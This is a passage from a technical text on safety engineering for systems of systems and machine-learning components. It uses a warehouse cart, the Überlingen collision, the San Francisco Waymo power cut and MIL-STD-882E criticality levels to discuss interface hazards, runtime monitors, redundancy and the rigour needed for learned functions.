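before any margin. The contractor guarantees to keep three metres back. In return, the cart's owner has to guarantee that the cart will never brake harder than it does now, which is an odd promise for a safety engineer to make. But if the owner fits brakes twice as strong, the cart stops in half a metre instead of one, the necessary gap grows to three and a half metres, and a forklift three metres behind hits the cart at one metre per second. The better brakes make the cart safer for people in front of it and more dangerous for anyone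 behind it. Without the agreement, the cart's owner would have had no reason to tell the contractor about them.

Maier argues that when the parts are highly independent, the interfaces are the architecture, because a central designer has nothing else to design. He also advises choosing carefully what to control. The group that standardised MPEG digital video specified how to decompress a video stream but deliberately left compression open, so that companies could cooperate on the standard and still compete. For the warehouse, this suggests an agreement that covers gaps, speeds and braking but leaves the choice of forklift to the contractor. The contractor also needs a reason to sign, such as fewer delays behind stopped carts.

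SEBoK notes that systems of systems often run without such explicit agreements because they have no top-level authority. It also warns that owners may misunderstand data from a system built for another setting. For example, "aisle clear" might mean "no vehicles" to the dispatch service and "no people" to the cart.

### Task 209, the Pentagon's analysis for systems of systems

The Department of Defense added a system-of-systems hazard analysis, Task 209, to its safety standard in 2012. The task description is less than two pages long, and the task applies only if the customer writes it into the contract. The customer must specify the systems and their architecture. Where relevant, the customer also supplies a concept of operations, the likely locations of the systems and the distances between them, and any preferred methods.

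The contractor then searches for hazards that would not exist if the systems operated separately. People count as elements of the combined system, with their own inputs and outputs. The contractor identifies where in the architecture each hazard arises and which interface, data and stakeholders it involves, then rates its severity and probability on the standard's usual scales. The contractor produces a description of the combined system, a record of the methods and assumptions, entries in the hazard tracking system, and special requirements to remove or reduce the hazards. The contractor must also verify and validate that the measures work.

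Task 209 lists no questions to ask at an interface. The closest substitute is the standard's functional hazard analysis task, in which engineers consider what happens if each interface is lost, degraded or malfunctioning, or works at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Here is what each of these failures would mean for a message from the dispatch service that closes an aisle while staff count stock there.

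| Deviation | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Lost | A cart enters an aisle where people are on ladders |
| Degraded | Only half the carts get the message, and staff who see those carts stay out assume that all of them will |
| Malfunctioning | The service closes the wrong aisle |
| Late | A cart already in the aisle stops beside a ladder and blocks the way out |
| Out of sequence | An old "open" message arrives after the new "closed" one, and carts drive in |

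An obvious remedy is to number and timestamp every message and have the carts treat an aisle as closed unless they have received an "open" message in the last ten seconds. The team would trace the hazard to the aisle entrance, the radio link, the aisle-status data and the companies at either end.

But this remedy creates another hazard. If the dispatch server fails, every cart in the building stops within about ten seconds, which is safe for each cart but leaves some of them blocking fire exits. A team that examines interfaces one at a time can easily miss this, so it should also ask what single event would make all the vehicles do the same thing at once.

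The task also assumes a customer who can order the analysis and a contractor with enough access to test the remedies. This holds for directed systems and usually for acknowledged ones. In a virtual system, each owner can only analyse its own system and assume the worst about its neighbours.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will meet. At high altitude, about 35 seconds before the closest approach, it advises one crew to climb and the other to descend.

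The timeline comes from the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller is busy with a third aircraft |
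| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

German accident investigators (the BFU) found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction on either aircraft (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). At air traffic control, one controller was doing the work of two while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning. The BFU judged that the controller should have told the Tupolev's crew to descend at least a minute earlier.

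TCAS is designed to cope with such a lapse, but it failed to prevent the collision because the two crews had different rules about whether to obey it or the controller. According to the FAA, the Boeing's airline had trained its pilots to put TCAS first, while the Tupolev's airline had trained its pilots to do the opposite. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although the BFU also found a clear statement in the rules that pilots must not manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

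The designers of TCAS had assumed that no crew would manoeuvre against an advisory, but nobody had secured an interface agreement guaranteeing this from every airline. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had already given warning of the hazard. A Boeing 747 descended on a controller's instruction, against its own TCAS advisory to climb, while the other aircraft descended on the advice of TCAS. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision at the last moment.

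An analysis along the lines of Task 209 could have exposed the problem. The crew is an element with two inputs, the controller and TCAS. Asking what happens if the controller's instruction is late leads fairly directly to a case where the two inputs arrive within seconds of each other and conflict. An STPA diagram would show the same conflict, with the controller and TCAS both commanding one aircraft. An analyst who simply multiplied the probability of a controller's lapse by the probability of a TCAS fault would have missed it, because the controller's late correction led the crew to disregard TCAS.

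Three months after the crash, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if the controller says otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. It later recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically, since the Zurich controller never learned that TCAS had contradicted him. It also recommended auditing airlines to make sure that all crews respond alike, because the rule protects an aircraft only if the other aircraft's crew follows it too.

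### What learned components add

None of the systems involved in the Überlingen collision used machine learning. Machine learning makes interface hazards harder to find because a learned component may depend on features of neighbouring systems that no one thought of as an interface.

Suppose the forklift contractor fits warning lamps that shine a bright blue spot on the floor. The cart's vision model was trained on images without blue light, so it may now fail to detect workers standing in it, even though the lamps are a sensible safety measure and change nothing in the agreement about gaps and braking. Anything the camera can see is an input to the model, including the colour of another company's lamps.

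*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, calls for revalidating AI systems periodically or whenever a relevant event occurs, because updates, learning or new surroundings can change their performance. The cart's owner can apply that rule to its own updates through ordinary change control, but not to another company's update it doesn't know about. The interface agreement should therefore require notice of changes that a neighbour's sensors might detect, preferably with sample images. Even then, five companies that each release one update a month produce sixty changes a year, or about one every six days. SEBoK notes that testing the whole system after every change can be prohibitively expensive, and that often the only good measures of performance come from real operation or from modelling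 and simulation.

Similar models can also fail together. At a crossing, the cart's owner might rely on the contractor's automated forklift to notice a kneeling worker the cart misses, and the contractor might rely on the cart in the same way. If the two suppliers adapted the same public model and kept the same blind spot, the forklift adds little more protection than a second copy of the cart's own detector would. A company that ran both vehicles could discover this by comparing their models, but two companies with confidential supply contracts may never find out unless the agreement between them requires them to disclose where their models and training data came from.

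Feedback between learned policies is even harder to foresee. In a hypothetical case, the forklifts learn that carts always give way, so they save time by passing two metres away instead of three. The cart's developers retrain their model every month on recorded trips. In the new recordings, a forklift two metres away usually passes harmlessly, so the updated model brakes later for it. Both changes reduce the safety margin, although nobody has changed a requirement and each model may score better than before on its own data. This mechanism doesn't require machine learning. Maier notes that the Internet's distributed protocols were very prone to collective effects, and that engineers had to choose their settings carefully to keep the network from collapsing.

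One defence is to write limits into the agreement that stay fixed when the policies change, such as "a forklift never passes within three metres of a moving cart". In their student thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) call statements of what a system must not do under any conditions negative requirements. They report that US defence acquisition does not yet have structured methods for developing and testing them. Even so, a neighbouring owner can use such a limit more easily than an accuracy figure, because the owner can design around it.

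### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

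Waymo gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, which led to a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its service was new, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. As the power cut went on, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

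Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. That may well be right, but its account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of people answering them or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars contributed.

The fleet, the power company, the city's traffic lights, the police who directed traffic by hand, and every other driver together form a system of systems in Maier's sense. The fleet alone does not, because one company runs all of it. The wider arrangement is close to the virtual type. The power company owed Waymo no guarantee that the lights would stay on, and drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi had no agreement with anyone.

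In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which he suggests could be difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. He also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would, though he doesn't claim to know how Waymo's system works.

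### How a fleet of compliant vehicles can stall

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly remote help can run out. If $N$ vehicles each make $r$ requests an hour and each request takes $s$ hours to answer, the average number of busy operators is

$$B = N \times r \times s$$

If a thousand vehicles each need two minutes of help once every two hours, they make 500 requests an hour, which keeps about 17 operators busy. The company hires 25 operators, 50% more than the average load requires.

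Then the traffic signals lose power, and each vehicle needs help ten times an hour. By the same formula, the fleet now needs about 333 operators. The 25 on duty can answer only 750 requests an hour, so each of the thousand vehicles gets help about once every 80 minutes. In that time it spends two minutes being helped, four driving to the next dark signal and 74 waiting. At any moment, about 50 vehicles are driving, 25 are getting help and 925 are standing still. If the vehicles reach dark signals at random times, the fleet gets close to this state in about 15 minutes.

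Every vehicle has met its requirement to stop and ask when unsure, and every operator has answered in two minutes. The fleet as a whole lacks a requirement that limits how often vehicles ask for help. With 25 operators, a thousand vehicles can make at most 0.75 requests each per hour, even in the worst event the company plans for, and the engineers should make that limit a requirement for the vehicle software. Neither a test with one vehicle nor a year of ordinary service in which the traffic lights stayed on would reveal the need for it.

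Waymo's published remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively" and make fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also weakens a safety check that the company introduced, so safety at dark junctions depends more on the cars' own decisions. Extra operators would preserve the check, but Waymo would have to pay about 300 people to stand by for a rare event.

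Neither remedy is enough if the communications network also fails. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that if vehicles mishandle a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they could cope with an earthquake. Smith notes that cars with no wireless connection could not receive remote help. He has long argued for a minimum standard for the state in which an automated car may come to rest, and thinks that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably deserves a lower automation rating. In an earthquake, a vehicle that cannot reach an operator would have to move out of the way of ambulances on its own.

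## Choosing an architecture that limits what a model error can do

In the power-cut calculation, every vehicle responded to uncertainty in the same way, by stopping and requesting human input. Engineers decide on such responses when they choose the system's architecture, meaning its parts and the connections between them. They should choose it before setting requirements for the model, because the architecture determines how many of the model's errors can hurt anyone. It also affects how much control the software has, and therefore the level of rigour required.

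### The design order of precedence

The Department of Defense ranks the remedies for a hazard from most to least effective and calls the ranking the design order of precedence. A team moves down the ranking only when the more effective remedies are not feasible or leave too much risk. The list below applies the ranking to a cart that might strike a worker its vision model has missed.

| Remedy | On the cart |
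|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design | Keep the goods in racks that people cannot enter |
| Reduce the risk by altering the design | Lower the top speed and pad the front |
| Add engineered features or devices | Fit a laser scanner that brakes the cart whatever the vision model reports |
| Provide warnings | Fit a buzzer |
| Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Issue bright vests and teach supervisors to look before tapping "resume" |

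Designers can sometimes get close to eliminating the hazard. McDermid and colleagues give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, an autonomous system that keeps people off the tracks with physical barriers and controls the trains with signals. Somebody can prop open a gate across an ordinary warehouse aisle, so the gate is a weaker remedy and the team should record it as an engineered feature.

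Halving the cart's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, whatever the model outputs. Collecting more training images also counts as altering the design, because it should make a collision less likely. But the team can only estimate that benefit by testing, whereas it can calculate the effect of a lower speed in advance.

The buzzer should sound whenever the cart moves. If the vision model triggers it, it stays silent when the model misses someone, which is when the worker most needs the warning. Training and vests are the least preferred measures, and the Department of Defense advises against using them as the only remedy for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. Relying on a supervisor to watch the carts is therefore not an adequate defence against a worker being crushed.

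Most architectures proposed for learned components are engineered features. Their designers expect the model to make errors, so the features are meant to interrupt the sequence of events before an error hurts anyone.

### Safety envelopes and backup controllers

The simplest of these architectures is a safety envelope, a set of limits that conventional software applies to the model's output. The *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023), a draft that the European space standards body ECSS issued for public comment, calls it a safety cage. In one of its examples, a model controls the pressure in a spacecraft's propulsion pipes, and a fixed rule blocks any command for a pressure above the pipes' limit. A reviewer can check that rule without knowing anything about the model.

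An envelope can catch a dangerous output only if the output falls outside its limits, as an excessive pressure does. "No person" is one of the vision model's two normal answers, so no limit on the output can show when that answer is false.

Physics sometimes provides a better check. In another ECSS example, a model estimates the distance between two spacecraft from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method of predicting an object's position from its motion so far, calculates the range in which the next estimate should fall. An estimate that suddenly jumped by fifty metres would fall outside this range. An error that grows by a few centimetres at a time is harder to catch, because it shifts the expected range along with it if the filter relies on the model's own earlier estimates.

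A more ambitious pattern is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system, a simpler safe controller stands by, and a monitor decides when to switch. When the high-performance controller is a learned model, nobody has to verify it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority to situations where the assumptions behind it still hold.

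On the cart, the safe controller might only brake in a straight line. Suppose the monitor reads the laser scanner ten times a second and the brakes take a further tenth of a second to engage. In the worst case, the cart rolls 0.4 metres before it starts to slow and another metre before it stops. The monitor must therefore take over when an object is 1.4 metres away, or sooner if the object is moving towards the cart.

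The pattern assumes that the safe controller can recover from any situation in which it takes over, so engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. ECSS warns that switching itself may take the system through unsafe states. For example, hard braking can tip a tall load or give a following forklift too little time to react.

The monitor may also check for too few problems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing driving filters focus on immediate dangers, such as collisions and leaving the drivable area. A turn into an empty aisle passes those checks even if the cart's battery will run out in front of the fire exit.

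### Redundant and diverse sensing

ECSS describes a lunar lander that uses a model to estimate its height so that it can fire its engines in time. Firing late causes a crash, while firing early wastes fuel, which is acceptable if the lander has a good reserve. The engineers could add a second laser rangefinder, a camera or a conventional algorithm that is coarser but more predictable. When two readings disagree, the lander can act on the shorter distance, because firing early is the less harmful mistake. With three readings, it can take a vote. ECSS also suggests giving the conventional method more weight as the lander nears the surface.

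By the same reasoning, the cart can brake if either the camera or the scanner reports an obstacle, but then it stops for the false alarms of both. If the camera causes ten needless stops a shift and the scanner causes thirty different ones, the cart stops needlessly forty times, which was enough for the supervisor to start tapping "resume" without looking.

Redundant channels help only to the extent that they fail at different times. *GURU* reports that, after experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, the main concern about shared-cause failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to build the channels differently, which is called design diversity. A second camera with a separately trained model gives the cart some diversity. A laser scanner gives it more, because it supplies its own light and so still works in a dark aisle. However, plastic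 film can confuse both the scanner and the camera.

### Detectors for unfamiliar conditions

A cart can also stop or slow down when conditions differ from those it was built for. An operating-domain detector checks whether the cart is still within its stated conditions. A novelty detector detects inputs unlike the training examples. Such inputs can occur even inside the operating domain.

Both kinds of detector make mistakes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but the car may need computer vision to recognise fog. A vision component trained on examples will sometimes miss fog, and the car will then keep driving in conditions its designers excluded.

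Novelty detectors compare the model's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones. They can miss a new object because a network learns to represent only what its training task required. Suppose the cart's network learned to distinguish standing people from low pallets mostly by height. A mechanic lying on a wheeled board may then produce almost the same representation as a pallet, so the detector does not flag the mechanic as unfamiliar.

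Developers can test a detector by holding back some unusual objects during training and then counting how many it detects. The result predicts performance in service only if the unusual objects encountered there resemble the ones held back, and the National Academies committee says nobody can check this before deployment. For the operating-domain detector, the committee recommends that independent teams specify and collect the test data, so that one team's oversights matter less.

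Making the detector more sensitive also has a drawback, because more false alarms will stop the cart. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the detector raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000, the cart stops about 29 times per shift.

Slowing down is often a better response to uncertainty than stopping. The committee advises designers to have the system reduce uncertainty or hedge against it, for instance by approaching an unknown object slowly or turning up the headlights. Designers can also choose an operating domain whose limits ordinary instruments can measure. For example, the cart can use a light meter, with no machine learning, to detect that an aisle is too dark.

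### Safe states and human takeover

All the patterns that end in braking assume that a stationary cart is safe, which is usually true in a warehouse, except in places such as fire exits. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, and neither does a lunar lander halfway through its descent, which would crash if it switched off its engines.

The backup for such a system must still do the job, even if less well, so the lander's coarse algorithm must be good enough to land with. Designers may also have to ensure that the system acts while a safe option remains, for example by making a delivery drone turn back while it has enough battery to reach a landing site. McDermid and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect an autonomous system always to stay inside its operating domain. They therefore want engineers to plan how the system will enter and leave that domain safely, and to show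 how it will stay safe outside the domain when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

Handing control to a person is often impractical because people need time to understand the situation. If a driver who has been reading takes five seconds to understand the road, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres before the driver is in control. Handing over a second before an impact might also be unethical, because the driver could be blamed for a crash they had no time to prevent. A handover works when the system can stay safe by itself until the person is ready. In one ECSS example, a person checks a model's mission plan before a rocket launch, when there is time to find a mistake.

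### How much a monitor helps

Suppose the cart's model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, a demand being any occasion when a person is in the cart's path. A monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with the model's errors, both fail together in

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

of demands. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the model's errors come from a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as plastic film across the aisle. Write $p$ for the model's error rate, $s$ for the share of errors with a shared cause and $m$ for the monitor's miss rate on the other errors. The joint rate is

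$$p\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,] = 0.001 \times [\,0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01\,] = 0.0000595$$

or about 6 in 100,000. In a busy warehouse with a million demands a year, the cart would fail to react about 60 times instead of 10. A worker might step aside on many of those occasions, but that still leaves six times as many chances of a collision.

Shared causes account for 50 of the 60 failures, so a better monitor would help little. If its miss rate on the other errors fell a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, there would still be about 50 failures a year. Keeping the original monitor but reducing the shared causes from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would cut failures to about 20 a year.

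### What could show that the failures are independent

Engineers can start by listing everything the model and the monitor both depend on, such as power, memory, lighting, maps and training data. The people and tools that build them also belong on the list. For the more critical space applications, ECSS recommends hardware that limits shared resources, so that a failure in the model does not spread to the safety cage. One telecoms practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) argued that the AI system that generates an AI component should not also generate its guardrails, for the same reason that developers should not test their own code.

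Even with no shared parts, the model and the monitor can fail together, because some situations are difficult for any design. Suppose workers kneeling behind plastic film make up 1 per cent of demands but cause 90 per cent of the model's errors. The monitor misses 1 in 10 of these workers, although it misses only 1 in 100 over all demands. Even if the two fail independently within this group, both miss a worker in about $0.001 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$ of all demands, or 9 in 100,000, which is worse than in the shared-cause example.

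The most direct evidence comes from testing the monitor on the model's actual errors. A test on ordinary images could show a miss rate of only 1 in 100 and fail to reveal causes that make both the model and the monitor fail. With 300 model errors, the team would expect the monitor to miss about 3 if the two failed independently, and about 18 if 5 per cent of the errors had a cause that also made the monitor fail. Collecting 300 errors takes around 300,000 demands, or less than four months in the busy warehouse. If the model erred only once in a million demands, collecting them would take 300 years.

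Staged trials are faster. The team can hang plastic film, dim the lights and place dummies in awkward positions to see whether the camera and scanner fail together. These trials can reveal a shared weakness, but they cover only the conditions the team thought to stage, so they cannot show that the two sensors fail independently across the whole operating domain.

Training can also undermine the independence of the model and its monitor. ECSS recommends penalising the model during training for outputs that approach or break the safety cage's limits, which should reduce interventions. Suppose the model makes 1,000 errors, the monitor catches 990, and this training removes 900 of those 990. The model now makes 100 errors, but the monitor still misses 10, so its miss rate has risen from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Applying the old miss rate to the remaining 100 errors would predict one missed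 error, a tenth of the actual number.

### Safe use of AI or safe AI

The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, make a general case for relying on architecture. They argue that people pay too much attention to making AI itself safe and too little to using it safely. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing alone cannot justify trust in a critical system. Engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require.
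2. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about learned components, so they have to treat those components as untrusted black boxes.
3. Further training, fine-tuning and prompting cannot make a language model dependable, because it has huge numbers of individually rare defects.
4. When a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify its hazards and work out how dependable it must be.
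5. Checks outside the model, arranged in several layers, can prevent a single failure from causing an accident.

They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem, and conclude that engineers should stop trying to do it and concentrate on systems that use AI safely.

The claim about black boxes applies to the cart's vision model. The claim about rare defects shows that training is not enough on its own, but not that it is useless. In the monitor calculation, $p$ multiplies everything else, so cutting the model's errors to a tenth makes the whole system ten times safer if the monitor still catches the same proportion. Bloomfield and Rushby describe improvements inside the model as "welcome and necessary", which is hard to reconcile with telling people to stop making them.

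Other engineers want both architectural safeguards and work on the models themselves. The National Academies committee concludes that developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating domain. ECSS considers safety cages necessary for now but expects engineers to remove parts of them as methods of verifying models improve.

The claim about a specific purpose also holds for the cart, though it gets harder to apply as a system becomes more general. The argument therefore depends mostly on the external checks, and perception is a difficult case for them.

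### When the monitor needs the same judgement

Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that an interactive system needs a model of its surroundings to decide what to do. In an autonomous vehicle, learned perception builds that model, and they hold that nobody can assure the model's accuracy. A monitor that uses the same model inherits its mistakes. If the cart's map leaves out a kneeling worker, a monitor that checks the planned route against the map will approve a route through the worker. A Simplex monitor without its own source of information can therefore be a strong defence against bad driving decisions but a weak one against bad perception.

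Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a monitor for perception may also need AI, but they ask for AI-based checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. The ECSS handbook instead advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Asking for a more reliable checker is problematic because a team that had a better person detector would use it as the main detector.

The solution is to give the monitor an easier task. The laser scanner only has to detect whether something solid is within 1.4 metres, without recognising people. But it will also stop the cart for boxes and loose sheeting. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) identifies this kind of limited performance as a major bottleneck. It proposes letting the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designers normally prohibit, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantees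 still hold. A cautious version for the cart would let the camera add obstacles to the scanner's list but never remove them. This might detect more people, but the cart would still stop for sheeting. If the camera could remove obstacles, its errors could make the monitor ignore a real one.

When the cart collects a pallet, the monitor can't use an easier check than the vision model's, because the forks have to touch something solid. The monitor must distinguish a pallet from a kneeling worker, which is the same judgement the vision model may get wrong. A second model would help only to the extent that the team could show that the two make different errors.

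A measure higher in the design order of precedence would be better. If the cart covers the last metre at 0.1 metres per second and has touch-sensitive strips on its forks, it can stop about a centimetre after contact, even with a tenth of a second's delay. A worker whom both models missed would probably get a bruise instead of a crushed leg. The warehouse would have to accept that the last metre takes ten seconds for every pallet.

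## Deciding how much rigour the AI function needs

Once a team has an architecture, it can use the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, the US defence standard, to set the level of rigour for each software function. Civil standards for aircraft, cars and industrial machinery use comparable grades, called assurance or integrity levels.

### Control categories and the criticality index

The Department of Defense sorts software functions into five control categories:

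- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls hardware that could hurt someone, and nothing else can detect a mistake and intervene safely.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also covers a display that requires an operator to take a set action immediately.
- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that somebody or something else has to complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has the same kind of backup.
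- Category 4, influential: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- Category 5, no safety impact: the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant or time-sensitive information.

Engineers then assign the function a severity. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, 2018), a guide for US military programmes, bases the severity on the worst consequence the function's failure could have before any mitigation. The matrix, given here from the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E, combines the category and the severity into a software criticality index, where 1 requires the most rigour.

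| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk on record if the team leaves work out |
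|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

The index sets how much work the team must do before anyone can judge how much risk the software adds to the system. It does not rate that risk. If the team leaves out some of the work at levels 1 to 4, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an appointed authority can accept the risk in the last column.

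### One obstacle detector, several classifications

If the warehouse cart fails to detect a person, it could kill them, so the severity is Catastrophic. The index then depends on what surrounds the detector.

| Arrangement | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The detector alone decides whether the cart moves | 1 | 1 |
| One independent interlock, a laser scanner, can also stop the cart | 2 | 1 |
| A scanner and a radar, each with its own controller, must both allow the cart to move | 3 | 2 |
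| A driver watches the route, and the detector adds a warning | 4 | 3 |
| A driver cannot see the route and must brake when the detector gives a warning | 2 | 1 |
| The same driver gets the warning too late to stop | 1 | 1 |

Adding the scanner makes the cart safer but leaves the index at 1, because the matrix assigns categories 1 and 2 the same index when a mishap could kill someone. To reach category 3, the team needs a second independent safeguard and has to show that both work in each hazardous condition it has identified. If plastic film across an aisle blocks the scanner's view, only the radar remains, and on a strict reading the detector returns to category 2 and an index of 1.

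The last three rows concern a detector that only advises a person, here a forklift driver. Category 4 is only for information that the driver can ignore without causing a mishap, so a supplier can't put all three rows there just because the driver makes the decision. If the load blocks the driver's view, for example, the driver depends on the warning.

A loaded forklift travelling at two metres per second needs four metres to stop, including the driver's one-second reaction. The detector is only required to warn the driver of people at three metres, so the forklift would still be moving at about 1.4 metres per second when it reached them. Neither the driver nor anything else can prevent the collision, so the function belongs in category 1.

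The standard's note on displays in category 2 is confusingly worded. It includes the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this describes a driver who has no time to spare or too little. The drafters presumably meant the opposite. The choice of reading doesn't matter for a Catastrophic hazard, because the index is 1 either way, but for a Critical hazard it determines whether the team has to analyse the code.

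A person with plenty of time may not check the advice either. Suppose the software tells the supervisor that the aisle is clear, and the supervisor must tap "resume" before the cart moves. This looks like part of category 3 because the supervisor completes the command, but a supervisor who taps forty times a shift without looking is not an independent safeguard. Before relying on the supervisor, the team could stage some false "clear" messages and see how many the supervisor notices. Missed obstacles are even harder to catch, because the detector gives the driver no message to check.

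The team can also lower the index by lowering the severity. If a cart is so slow that it could at worst bruise someone, the severity is Negligible, and even a detector acting alone gets an index of 4. A speed limit in the control software would probably not count, because the guide uses severity before mitigation, but a motor that cannot go any faster should count.

### Why code analysis fails for a learned function

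An index of 1 requires the team to analyse code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list questions to review, such as whether the code performs the intended function, whether it contains unused parts and whether two processes could corrupt the same data. Reviewers can answer these questions about the program that runs a neural network, but the same program could recognise parcels instead of people if it were loaded with different trained weights.

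Level 1 testing has the same problem. The guide requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The rule "brake if the scanner detects something, or if the model reports a person and the distance is under three metres" has three conditions, and four well-chosen tests are enough. The arithmetic of an image classifier contains hardly any such decisions. A single photograph can exercise nearly every line of its code, so a team could report almost complete coverage after one test.

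Testers can't try every input. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that a team probably could not complete the level 1 tasks for a learned function that could lead to a catastrophe. They advise giving the function less control, with category 3 as the goal, until suitable methods of analysis exist.

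The test case is a fictional pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages. A neural network steers each robot over the last stretch by recognising the recipient. Giving the package to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap, and some people nearby look much like the recipient from the side. Checks that do not use the network, such as an access code and an identity card, would take the final decision away from it.

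This advice fits the guide's detailed task list well. In the requirements, design, coding and test phases, five tasks apply only at level 1:

- following every path through a safety function
- confirming that every variable and statement in critical modules has a defined behaviour
- walking through the code
- inspecting the code for faults
- testing to MC/DC

All five tasks are about code, so moving to level 2 removes the tasks that suit a network least, but it still requires design analysis. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in their slides for the same work, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA) of Artificial Intelligence/Machine*, ask what architecture, design or code analysis means when even the developer has limited understanding of how the network works. Engineers do not understand the network any better at level 2, so only the extra safeguards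 justify the lower level.

Completing the code tasks may be worse than failing to complete them. A team that admits it can't analyse the network has to record a High risk, which the authority can accept only with the formal agreement of the users' representative. A team that reviews the arithmetic and marks the tasks complete has no risk to record, although it has learned just as little about which people the cart will fail to detect.

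### The Joint Services tasks applied to a model

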